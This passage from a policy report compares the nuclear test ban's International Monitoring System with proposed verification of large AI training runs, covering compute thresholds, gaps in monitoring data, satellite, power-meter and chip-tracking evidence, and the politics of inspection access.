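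Restoring missing data quickly would matter more than it does for the stations. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a limit of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month. The IMS standard allows a week of missing data each year, which would be long enough for a run to pass the lowest limit. An interruption of 12 months, like China's, would be long enough to pass the two lowest limits, or all four with 100,000 chips.

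Switching off the chips when a monitoring device stops sending data would give the host a strong reason to repair it quickly, because an idle data centre is very expensive, whereas a silent seismic station costs its host almost nothing. False alarms would be expensive too, so governments might refuse to sign. A contract dispute like the one that probably silenced China's stations would shut down data centres that had broken no limit.

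### What other countries could see for themselves

The most important difference is that a monitoring device in a data centre may have no substitute if the host withholds its data. Seismic waves, sound and air cross borders, so more than 25 stations could help identify an earthquake in Iran without PS21. Most signs of computation stay inside the building. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of each other's computations, which limits what they can verify without cooperation. They do not make the comparison with seismic waves at that point, so the conclusion about substitutes is this report's inference.

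*Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) argues that large-scale AI development is detectable because it needs so much physical equipment. The cooling equipment of large data centres is visible in satellite images. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Deliberate concealment would make even large sites harder to find. Satellite images also do not show what a data centre's chips are computing.

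Power consumption could reveal more. One experiment distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but it used a probe on the chip's own power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a more realistic meter placed farther from the chips. The meter detects a regular cycle in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. Foreign governments would normally need the electricity company's cooperation to get this data, and a host that had disconnected a monitoring device could also block access to the data.

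Sales records can help identify who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that more work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced, enough for 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each. Sales records also cannot show how an owner uses the chips. Inspectors could confirm where chips are, and Fist estimates that about 10,000 visits a year would give 90% confidence in their locations. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections a year. Inspectors, too, need the host's permission.

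People may be the best substitute. Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as well as devices. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, any of whom might have known if the project had broken a rule. An informant could reveal what a data centre is computing, which a satellite cannot. But other countries would find such evidence hard to check, whereas every signatory of the test ban can examine the IMS data.

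The contrast with the test ban is weaker for small events, because in both fields outside evidence gets worse as the activity gets smaller. Only one IMS station provided public evidence of the June 2020 event near Lop Nur, and Russia's 2019 plume stayed almost entirely over Russia. Observers abroad can still identify a large nuclear test, but they can learn little about even the largest data centre beyond its existence and size.

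### Is the test ban a good model?

Supporters can point out that the IMS works. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts it among the arms control systems with no known major failures. Egan recalls that doubts about telling earthquakes from underground explosions slowed progress towards a test ban, yet the network later detected all six North Korean tests. On this view, unsolved technical problems are a reason to do more research rather than give up on an agreement.

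Andersson Sundén and colleagues add evidence from 33 arms control treaties. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution in 47% of cases, compared with 5% for treaties between two states. Such institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IMS fits this common pattern, but that does not show the pattern would work for AI. The network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would also depend partly on voluntary data, the weakness that China, Iran and Russia exposed in the IMS.

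Fist goes further and credits seismic monitoring with making the test ban possible. The history only partly supports him. When states began to sign the treaty, the monitoring method had been tested, but the Secretariat did not certify any station until four years later. Having a tested method has also not been enough to bring the treaty into force.

Critics see the main problem as political. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a full test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. Daley expects AI monitoring to make such disputes worse, because data that show compliance can also reveal how a laboratory works or how much computing power a country could mobilize. States would then restrict access, which would leave more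 uncertainty and lead their rivals to demand more intrusive monitoring.

Daley values the joint trials by the Group of Scientific Experts as proof that technical work can come before political agreement. But he calls the group an "imperfect model" for AI because its work took two decades and could build on existing arms control. He recommends short rounds of joint testing for AI instead.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, which could start sooner than monitoring that depends on new devices. But this requires the kind of access that Daley expects governments to resist. The gateway is designed to reveal much less, so governments may accept it more easily once it works. Until then, they would have to choose between intrusive inspections and more uncertainty about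 what their rivals are doing.
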